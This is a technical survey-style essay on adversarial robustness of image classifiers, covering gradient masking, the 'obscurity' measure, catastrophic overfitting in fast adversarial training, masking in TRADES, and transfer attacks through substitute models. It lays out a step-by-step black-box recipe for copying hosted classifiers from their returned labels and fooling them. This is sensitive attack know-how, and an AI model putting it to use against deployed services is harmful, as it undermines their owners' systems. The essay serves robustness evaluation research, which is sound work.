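The loss t − 0.02 sin(100t) is a straight upward slope with small ripples on it. Its derivative, 1 − 2cos(100t), is −1 at t = 0, so going by the gradient alone, you would expect a step forward to lower the loss. But the ripples are never higher than 0.02, so any forward step longer than 0.02 raises it.

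In a problem with two classes, the label changes once the loss passes a fixed value. If the loss has to rise by 0.1 here, the attacker reaches the boundary at t = 0.1 without the ripples and at about t = 0.096 with them, so the rippled model is slightly easier to fool.

An attacker who follows the gradient in very small steps goes backward instead. The loss climbs to a small peak of about 0.007 at t = −0.0105, and the attack stops there because every small step now lowers the loss. Jumping farther back won't help either, since the loss can never rise by more than 0.02 in that direction.

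The attacker could avoid this trap by comparing two points farther apart. The loss changes by about +0.069 at t = 0.05 and by −0.069 at t = −0.05, so forward is the right direction. The ripples dominate the derivative because it describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, but they hardly affect how the loss changes over distances comparable to the budget.

### Obscurity, or what an attack misses

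Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, introduced a measure of how much an attack overlooks. They begin with the true adversarial risk, which is the average, over inputs, of the highest loss anywhere within the budget:

R(θ) = E[ max ℓ(x′, y) ], where the maximum is over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In place of this intractable maximum, an evaluation uses an attack f, which returns one changed input f(x) for each x:

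R_f(θ) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The obscurity of the model to that attack is the difference:

Obscurity(θ, f) = R(θ) − R_f(θ)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, obscurity equals the accuracy measured under the attack minus the robust accuracy. It can't be negative if the attack stays within the budget.

Mahmood and colleagues' ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks has a robust accuracy of zero at a budget of 16/255, so its obscurity to the cross-entropy attack is exactly the accuracy measured with that attack, 64.7 percentage points. Atzmon and colleagues' network has an obscurity of at least about 39 points, the difference between 79.67% and 40.22%. It could be higher, because the true robust accuracy may be lower than 40.22%.

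Obscurity depends on the attack as well as on the model. The linear classifier with k = 100 is highly obscure to FGSM with the cross-entropy loss in 32-bit arithmetic, but not at all obscure to an attacker who follows the gradient of s, so calling it "masked" without naming an attack is incomplete. Obscurity is also a matter of degree. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) similarly rejects the idea that gradient masking is all-or-nothing, and seeks a numerical measure that would let researchers compare networks.

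The definition is useful even when the robust accuracy is unknown. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking whether an attack would find adversarial examples if the model had any. One can often tell from the defense's design. For instance, if a model rounds its input, an attack that needs derivatives will probably miss adversarial examples, however many the model has.

They also argue that obscurity is bad for the defender, who can't measure the risk of a failure before deploying the model. It also makes adversarial training harder, because that training needs a fast way to find the model's errors.

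### From remaining errors to a working attack

An attacker still has to find the errors that masking leaves behind. In their work on hosted classifiers, Papernot and colleagues wrote that a model's sensitive directions "can be discovered by other means" even if the defender does not publish them. Their attack used a substitute model, which the attacker owns and trains to imitate the target.

Papernot and colleagues state in takeaway VI.1 of their 2016 survey that an attacker can use transfer to get around any defense that leaves the model's wrong predictions in place.

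The survey illustrates the idea with a model whose input is a single number. The defended model's output is flat around each training point and changes only farther away. An attacker starting at a training point finds a slope of zero, so they can't tell whether to increase or decrease the input. The substitute model has no such defense, so its output slopes over the same stretch. By following that slope, the attacker reaches an input that fools both models. With only one number, the attacker could simply try both directions, but an image has thousands of components, and trying every combination would take far too long.

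The argument from labels shows that the errors remain. Takeaway VI.1 is the stronger claim that a particular kind of attack will find them. Whether it will depends on how well adversarial examples transfer, which only experiments can show.

Uesato and colleagues found a case in which adversarial examples transferred badly. The defense, a network that cleaned each image before classification, kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier. When the researchers ran PGD on the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%, so the 75% would have been a very misleading estimate of robustness. Examples made on a substitute trained to imitate the defended system might have transferred better, but the researchers did not train one.

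### Where the argument stops

The argument from labels shows that adversarial examples exist, but not how hard they are to find. Suppose the input in the linear example is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 components. The boundary is 2 away in the direction −w. In a random direction it is typically √3,072 times as far, a distance of about 111, and half of all directions lead away from it. Two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be at most about 55 apart. Moving the image in a random direction is therefore very unlikely to change its label, even though a short step along −w would.

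A defender might hope that every other way of finding these directions is impractical too. Cryptography relies on this kind of difficulty, since a secret key exists but would take too long to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) formally defines a similar kind of robustness. It treats the attack as a game and calls learning computationally robust if no attacker from a given class can win much more often than some base rate.

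Ordinary gradient masking offers no such guarantee. In the linear example, a white-box attacker can undo it by reading the score instead of the probability. For a black-box attacker, the difficulty depends on how many queries the search takes, which researchers have to measure.

The argument is also exact only if the two models give the same label to every input, and many real defenses do not meet this condition. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a new network, whose boundary may differ from the old one's. Carlini and Wagner therefore had to measure distances to adversarial examples before they could conclude that distillation had little effect. For a defense that makes random choices, the condition is that both models give each label the same probability at every input.

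Two models can agree on every test image and still disagree a short distance away, where adversarial examples lie, so equal accuracy on test images doesn't show that they are equally robust. A better comparison is the share of test images for which the two models disagree somewhere within the perturbation budget. Their robust accuracies can't differ by more than that share, so the argument still holds approximately if the share is small. However, measuring the share requires a search much like the search for adversarial examples.

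Adversarial training deliberately changes the labels a model assigns near its training data. Papernot and colleagues trained a model for handwritten digits on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.3. Adversarial examples of the same size made with a substitute fooled it only 1.31% of the time. Hiding the target's gradient can't explain this result by itself, because the attack used the substitute's gradient. The training may have removed many of the model's errors, or moved them to places the substitute's examples no longer reached. The argument from labels isn't enough to tell which happened, so a claim that such a defense works needs tests with stronger attacks or a mathematical proof.

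## If training also moves the boundary, how much of the robustness is real?

Adversarial training is the hard case because it can make the model more robust by pushing the decision boundary away from the data, spoil the input gradient while leaving the boundary close, or do some of each. The training attack succeeds less often in all three cases, so we can't distinguish them using that attack alone.

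### Two ways to lower the training loss

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The quantity to be minimized is the adversarial risk from Uesato and colleagues' definition of obscurity. As in an evaluation, an attack has to stand in for the intractable maximum. The cheapest choice is a single FGSM step, δ_FGSM:

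min_θ E[ L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ]

The weights now have two effects. They determine the loss at the changed image, and they also determine the gradient that selects the change. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible enough model can therefore solve the single-step problem in two very different ways:

- No change within the budget causes a high loss. The model is robust.
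- Some changes within the budget cause a high loss, but FGSM does not find them. The training attack merely works badly.

The loss L(t) = t − 0.02·sin(100t) is an example of the bad solution. Its slope at t = 0 points the wrong way, so a single-step attacker with a budget of 0.1 steps to t = −0.1, where the loss is 0.11 lower than at the start. At t = 0.1, the loss is 0.11 higher than at the start. The training loss includes only the lower value, so nothing pushes the weights to correct an error at t = 0.1.

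### A gradient less useful than a random step

Tramèr and colleagues found this in a large network. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs and single-step adversarial examples. They made the examples with a variant of FGSM that moves an image toward the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The network resisted single-step attacks, and multi-step examples rarely transferred between models, so Kurakin and colleagues expected it to resist black-box attacks too.

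Tramèr and colleagues measured its error rate on 10,000 images with a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step, computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps, computed on the network itself | 86.3% | 58.3% |
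| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

An attack on the ordinary network works much better with that network's own gradient than with one from Inception v4. The reverse is true of the adversarially trained network, where an attack using its own gradient raises the error rate by less than five percentage points, while examples transferred from Inception v4 raise it by about fourteen.

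The attack in the last row was new. The attacker first moves every pixel up or down at random by α, then computes the gradient at the resulting image x′ and uses the rest of the budget:

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

This is the FGSM form; the version in the table steps toward the least likely class instead. With α set to half of ε, the attack computes one gradient and stays within the budget. It still caused more errors in the adversarially trained network than two gradient steps did, so a random first step was more useful than one along the network's gradient. The problem was milder in a second network, Inception ResNet v2, whose error was 21.4% under the direct attack, 37.5% with the random step and 41.6% with two gradient steps.

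The rippled loss suggests why randomness helps. Its slope is misleading at t = 0 but points the right way over two thirds of each ripple, so an attacker who starts at a random point on the ripples will usually move forward.

The gradient of the adversarially trained Inception v3 had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so it had not vanished. Its direction had changed, though. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step changes (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Single-step examples computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other models. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary network. If the network had simply become resistant to strong examples, the examples computed on it should have remained as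 effective against other models.

### Counting the directions that fool a network

Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many separate directions around an image lead to an error. If the loss is roughly linear, a full gradient-sign step raises it by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute components. They showed how to construct k mutually perpendicular changes, each of l-infinity size ε, that on average raise the loss by at least

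ε‖g‖₁ / √k

Each of 100 such changes thus has about a tenth of the effect of the full step. The researchers then tested up to 100 directions around each of 500 correctly classified images and counted how many of the changes fooled the network.

For 30% of the images, more than 50 directions fooled the ordinary Inception v3. For about 80% of the images, no direction aligned with the gradient fooled the adversarially trained network at budgets of 10/256 and above. For most of the rest, 90 or more did.

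The 80% can't be called safe, because the method only tries directions chosen using the gradient. With a budget of 16/256, the random-step attack fooled the same network on more than half of the images it normally classifies correctly, so many of the 80% must have had adversarial examples that the method did not find.

### Training on other models' examples

The bad solution is possible because the network's weights influence the attack used to train it. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed as a remedy, weakens that link by taking some of the adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights, so training cannot make those examples weaker.

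For Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the error under the worst of 20 transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. The error under the direct single-step attack rose from 21.4% to 26.0%, as one would expect if the gradient had become more informative. The gain against transferred attacks did not extend to white-box iterative and random-step attacks, which caused about as many errors as they had in the original adversarially trained Inception v3.

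The gain against transferred attacks did not fully last either. In a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that a newer transfer attack reduced the accuracy of their most robust network to 22%. By then, researchers had managed to run adversarial training with multi-step attacks on ImageNet, with better results.

### Evidence that the boundary moved

Papernot and colleagues compared direct and transferred attacks on smaller networks. They trained MNIST digit classifiers on FGSM examples with a budget of either 0.15 or 0.3, then attacked them with FGSM, computing the gradient either on the model itself or on a substitute trained to copy its labels. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

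| Training budget | Attack budget | Gradient from the model | Gradient from the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With the smaller training budget, the substitute's gradient was much more useful for attacks than the model's own, as happens with gradient masking. With the larger budget of 0.3, attacks using either gradient failed about 99% of the time at 0.3. At 0.4, the attack using the model's own gradient was stronger, as expected when that gradient is informative. This suggests that training at 0.3 moved the boundary. Papernot and colleagues concluded that defending against very small changes is a form of gradient masking and that defending against larger ones is more promising.

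But FGSM is a weak test, even when two versions of it give similar results. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their random-step attack, and it reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, provided stronger evidence by calculating robust accuracy exactly. They trained small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, then used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimization method, to check whether each network misclassified any input within 0.1 of each test image. They used the smaller radius because the calculation would have taken too long at 0.3. A network trained with single FGSM steps from random starting points had an exact robust accuracy of 96.8%. The PGD estimate was 97.53%, too high by less than one percentage point. A network trained with 40-step PGD had nearly the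 same results, with an exact accuracy of 96.7% and a PGD estimate of 97.66%.

Single-step training can therefore produce the robust solution as well as the bad one. MNIST is an unusually easy case, though. Tramèr and colleagues noted that turning each pixel black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues found that single-step training can switch from one solution to the other partway through. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, while the model remains robust to the FGSM attack used in training. They called this catastrophic overfitting. The next table shows how much the result depends on the details of training, at a budget of 8/255. The last column is accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

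| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

FGSM training from a random start took 12 minutes and PGD training took 69, so researchers have kept trying to make single-step training reliable.

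*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) documents one collapse. Around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment also fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. This is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it.

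FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the gradient is constant throughout the budget. With an alignment of 0.95, the gradient is nearly constant, so the training examples are close to the worst ones. With an alignment of 0.05, the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the loss a short distance away.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the same collapse in a network with one layer of four filters to a single filter. It had turned into an edge detector that amplifies faint noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero brought the alignment back from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find single filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

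Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by giving the model more varied examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every change in PGD training to a corner of the budget, where each pixel moves by exactly ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate for small changes. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35%, close to the 45.60% reached with a random start.

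### Why several steps usually help

In PGD training, the linear approximation has to hold only over one short step at a time. If the gradient at the original image is misleading, the gradient at the next point may correct the attack's direction. Gradient masking would survive training only if the gradients were misleading along the whole path. Otherwise, the attack would keep finding errors, and training would adjust the weights to remove them.

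Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with two-step PGD also collapses at larger budgets. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse in single-step training, even over 200 epochs, but made training take about three times as long.

Another remedy is a few batches of PGD training after each collapse, which were enough for the network to recover in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). A random start may only delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *SORA* (2026) lists further methods that adapt the size of the attack step during training.

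Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse at a finer scale. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under three-step PGD was 86%, so even an iterative attack can be too weak to reveal the collapse.

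Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged weights stayed robust during the event. Moving gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore gave almost no signal to move the weights back.

Pan proposes resetting the weights to their average whenever robustness on a validation set drops, and combined this reset with a single-step method that also penalizes differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too.

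Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor triggered by the training attack's pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the loss of features that several classes share. Both accounts could be compatible with Pan's, which is about where the weights go and why training does not bring them back.

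### Masking in TRADES

Masking can also appear in training that uses ten attack steps. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, minimizes

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities for the changed image differ from those for the clean one. The constant β sets how much stability counts relative to clean accuracy. As before, an attack approximates the maximum, so training can lower the second term either by making the predictions stable or by making the attack fail.

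Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that chance can decide which happens. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds gave these accuracies:

| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
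| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Someone choosing between the two networks by clean accuracy and PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is only about half as robust as the other. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses no gradients, so it should not beat a white-box attack by 16 points unless the gradient is misleading.

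Li and colleagues repeated the training ten times per setting and counted the runs in which accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

| β | Batch of 128 images | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A high learning rate also made masking more likely, as did a larger number of classes. With β = 1 and batches of 256, masking affected only one of six runs on CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes. Gradually lowering the learning rate did not solve the problem. In three CIFAR-100 runs with β = 1, accuracy averaged 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

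When masking set in, the network sometimes classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones. The training attack was then making images easier to classify, as the backward step does on the rippled loss. Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large weight update, and Li and colleagues based a fix on this. After each epoch, they estimated how much further the loss could rise from the point where PGD had stopped. If the estimate was too high, they added random noise to the images in the next ten batches, which forced larger updates.

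In the affected runs, the fix lowered average accuracy under PGD from 27.63% to 24.50% but raised it under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost the same as in regular runs. The networks therefore became more robust, although PGD alone would have suggested the opposite. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still lists the reliability of TRADES among five points on which the robustness-testing literature disagrees.

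### How robust are the best models now?

The strongest published figures come from RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defense. Bunzel recorded the leaders in July 2026:

| Images and l-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best clean accuracy of any ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
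| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The newest entries on the leaderboard, including the top three, date from 2024, so the figures may lag behind current research. The top three all use MeanSparse, a method that makes a network's internal features sparser after training.

Masking probably doesn't explain most of the progress since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The current leading network does much better under a stronger set of attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. Larger networks and more training data should raise the CIFAR-10 figure further, but perhaps not to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work that puts the ceiling for CIFAR-10 near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

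## How does a substitute model recover the directions?

An attacker who cannot use a model's gradient can train a second model to give the same answers and use its gradient instead. Papernot and colleagues attacked hosted classifiers this way, using only the returned labels and none of the target's training data.

Labels for many inputs show roughly where the target switches from one class to another, though a single label gives no information about slope. A substitute that reproduces the labels for all those inputs must have a boundary in similar places.

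### Training a substitute from labels

The hard part is choosing which inputs to send. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so the number of possible images has nearly 1,900 digits. Papernot and colleagues tried picking inputs with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from them, probably because noise looks nothing like the target's usual inputs. They therefore used the substitute itself to choose the next inputs:

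1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task. For images, a convolutional network is an obvious choice.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on the labeled images.
5. For each image x in the set, add a new image at x + λ · sgn(J(x)).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times.
7. Run FGSM or another gradient attack on the substitute, and send the resulting images to the target.

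The Jacobian of a network is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input component. In step 5, J(x) is the row of the substitute's Jacobian for the class that the target assigned to x. The attacker keeps only the signs of its entries and moves every pixel by λ, which was 0.1 in most of the experiments. The arithmetic is the same as in FGSM, but the goal is to make a useful training image. The step moves x in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, and the target's label for the new image corrects the substitute if it misclassifies that image.

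A positive λ raises the substitute's score for the assigned class, and a negative one lowers it. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign every few rounds gave a better copy. After nine rounds, the substitute agreed with a target network on 89.28% of test images, compared with 78.01% without switching. They suggested that switching helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels outside the allowed range, where they have to be clipped.

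The substitute does not have to be a good classifier to produce adversarial examples that fool the target. In a test on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, one substitute started from 500 seed images and reached 60.12% accuracy, while two others started from 1,000 and reached 71.42%. Adversarial examples made on the less accurate substitute fooled the target about as often as, or more often than, those made on the other two.

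The attacker also does not need to know the target's architecture. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.4, adversarial examples made on a substitute with the same architecture as the target fooled the target 75.74% of the time. The rate was 61–66% for other convolutional substitutes and 43–54% for substitutes with no convolutional layers.

### Counting the queries

Step 5 doubles the set each time, so n seed images grow to n · 2^ρ after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds and ten rounds, the attacker needs 102,400 labels. That could be expensive on a paid service, and the owner might notice that many queries.

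Papernot and colleagues cut the number with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The set doubles normally for the first σ rounds. After that, the attacker picks only κ images to extend in each round, so the total is

n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries. The copy is somewhat worse, agreeing with the target network 82.90% of the time after nine rounds instead of 89.28%, but still better than one made by the original method with neither refinement.

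The attacker uses all these queries to train the substitute. After that, the attacker can make adversarial examples for any number of new images without querying the target again.

### Attacks on hosted models in 2016

Papernot and colleagues first tested the method on MetaMind's online service, which automatically trained neural networks on uploaded data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could send the classifier images and read the labels it returned, but they could not see its architecture or weights.

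The researchers trained a substitute from 150 seed images in the MNIST test set, and it reached 81.20% accuracy. MetaMind's model mislabeled 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on the substitute with a perturbation size of 0.3. The paper reports 6,400 queries, which is the figure for 100 seeds and six rounds; the same formula gives 9,600 for 150 seeds. To rule out the possibility that the similarity between MNIST's training and test images had helped the attack, the researchers also drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad. The substitute trained from these seeds was only 67.00% accurate, but the target still mislabeled 78.72% of the examples made on it.

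They then attacked digit classifiers trained by Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, again with a budget of 0.3, and compared neural-network substitutes with logistic regression, a simple linear model. The table shows how often the hosted models mislabeled the altered images. For the 2,000-query row, they used reservoir sampling and the alternating step.

| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
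|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These were easy targets by later standards. Both models got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong, and Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, according to the company's documentation. The budget of 0.3 is also nearly ten times the 8/255 standard for CIFAR-10, although people can still read the digits. Still, the experiments showed that an outsider could find a hosted model's errors from a few hundred labels alone.

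### The same attack on distilled networks

None of the hosted services offered defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues trained their own distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM attacks computed directly on these networks mostly failed, but those computed on a substitute succeeded against them at every temperature.

The substitute attack in this test used the same steps as it would against an undefended network, so the attacker did not need to know about the distillation. Carlini and Wagner had restored the gradient by dividing the logits by the temperature, which requires access to the logits and some idea of why the gradient failed.

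### Why the substitute keeps its gradient

Papernot and colleagues explain that distillation flattens only the target's output, so the substitute's output still slopes. For example, the linear classifier with the confidence constant k has a loss gradient that rounds to zero at k = 100, but its labels are the same as at k = 1. If an attacker fits a logistic regression to labels from both sides of the boundary, the fitted weights have to point roughly along w to reproduce those labels. The labels don't depend on k, so the substitute's confidence depends on how the attacker trains it. If its probabilities also saturate, the attacker can use the gradient of its logits instead.

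The target does not need a gradient. Papernot and colleagues also copied a nearest-neighbor classifier, their original example of a model without useful gradients. A neural substitute with the alternating step matched 85.67% of the classifier's labels on test images. The same kind of substitute matched only 61.10% of the labels from a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, perhaps because a tree's output changes so abruptly.

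Two models that agree on test images can still disagree on inputs near those images, so agreement doesn't guarantee that the substitute's gradient will be useful against the target. Researchers have used three approaches to find out whether it is.

### Do the gradients agree?

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so if two networks had the same signs at an image, it would make the same change for both. Papernot and colleagues tested whether the signs were related. For each pixel, let p be the share of images for which the substitute's gradient is positive, q the same share for the target, and r the share for which both are positive. If the signs were independent, r would be close to p · q. A chi-square test adds up the discrepancies over all the pixels, for N images:

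χ² = Σ N(r − pq)² / (pq)

Two sets of random signs scored 596, while the substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, far above chance. The agreement was strongest near the middle of the image, where the digits are, and it grew as the substitute trained.

However, the score is a poor guide to which substitute to use. The substitute with the target's own architecture had the lowest score, yet its attacks transferred best. The test shows that the gradients are related, but not how much this helps an attacker.

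Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a more useful measure. Write g for the target's gradient and ĝ for the substitute's. With an l2 budget of ε, the attacker moves the image a distance ε along ĝ. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would move along g itself and raise the loss by ε · ‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

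A substitute's gradient can be useful to an attacker even if it has a low cosine with the true gradient. For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.1, an input with a score of 3 lies 0.54 from the boundary in the l2 norm. If the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.25 with the true one, an attacker who follows it has to move about 2.2 to cross the boundary. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 and would require a move of about 30, which is about 14 times as far.

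If the target masks its gradient, g may be zero, and the formula then predicts that no attack will have any effect. That prediction would be wrong because the slope at the image is a poor guide to how the score changes farther away, which is also why FGSM fails. The formula has to use a smoother score that gives the same labels, such as the gap between the target's logits.

Demontis and colleagues tested their measure on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the substitutes on a separate set of 5,900 digits and never queried the targets. The higher the cosine between two models' gradients, the closer the transferred attack came to the white-box one. Attacks also tended to transfer better from smoother substitutes, which were trained with a heavier penalty on large weights. The loss of these substitutes varied less with the training data, so an attack was less likely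 to exploit a quirk of one training set. Training the substitutes on only a fifth of the digits made little difference.

The targets included random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient. Small changes computed on most of the substitutes made the forests misclassify images. In one tree, a node classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In a second experiment, on Android malware, an attacker could change only a few features of each program, and the forests were much harder to fool because such a change rarely affected all the trees.

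### Do the models share their errors?

The other two approaches go beyond the gradient at the image and examine the errors themselves. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which a step of l2 length 5 fools a network. On an MNIST digit, a step of that length is as long as one that changes every pixel by about 0.18. For a fully connected network, they found an average of 44 such directions around each digit, and about 25 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. When they picked random changes of the same length from the space spanned by these directions, 99% fooled the original network and 89% fooled the second.

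With so many shared directions, an attacker can be imprecise and still succeed. Convolutional networks shared far fewer, with only about two of the about 15 directions that fooled one network also fooling the other. But random changes from the spanned space still misled the second network 63% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' boundaries. They moved in a straight line from a test digit until each model's label changed, then compared the distances. They did this along an adversarial direction, toward the nearest digit of another class, and toward a random point. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit in all three directions. An attack that goes a little past the substitute's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too.

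They repeated the measurement with an adversarially trained target. In the adversarial direction, the undefended network's boundary was 1.64 from the digit on average. The gap between that boundary and the target's was 0.32 when the target was undefended and 0.63 when it was adversarially trained. An attacker who used the undefended network instead of copying the target would need to move the digit about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27, well within the budget of 5. For this network, adversarial training had moved the boundary slightly and made the target look much safer than it was. This result is weak evidence about the stronger adversarial training that came later.

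### When transfer fails on a fragile model

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which two accurate but fragile models don't share their adversarial examples. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Then they altered two pixels in the center of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic one can multiply the two pixels and classify the digit by the sign of the product.

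Both models were still easy to fool after training on the altered images. The linear model failed under ordinary gradient attacks, and the quadratic model failed when the attacker changed the signs of the central pixels. Neither attack affected the other model, so an evaluator who attacked the quadratic model only with examples from the linear one would have found no weakness.

A practical defense can produce the same result. Uesato and colleagues tested a cleaning network on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, and its accuracy was 75% against transferred examples and 0% against a direct attack. The network had won a 2017 competition in which it faced more than 100 black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, PixelDefend's accuracy was 75% against transferred examples and less than 10% when Uesato and colleagues attacked the complete system.

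In both cases the surrogate had the same classifier as the target but no cleaning step. Uesato and colleagues point out that sharing some weights does not guarantee that an attack will transfer, and that even an unlimited search on the wrong surrogate may never find an example that works on the target. So although a successful transfer attack proves that the errors exist, a failed one is weak evidence of robustness.

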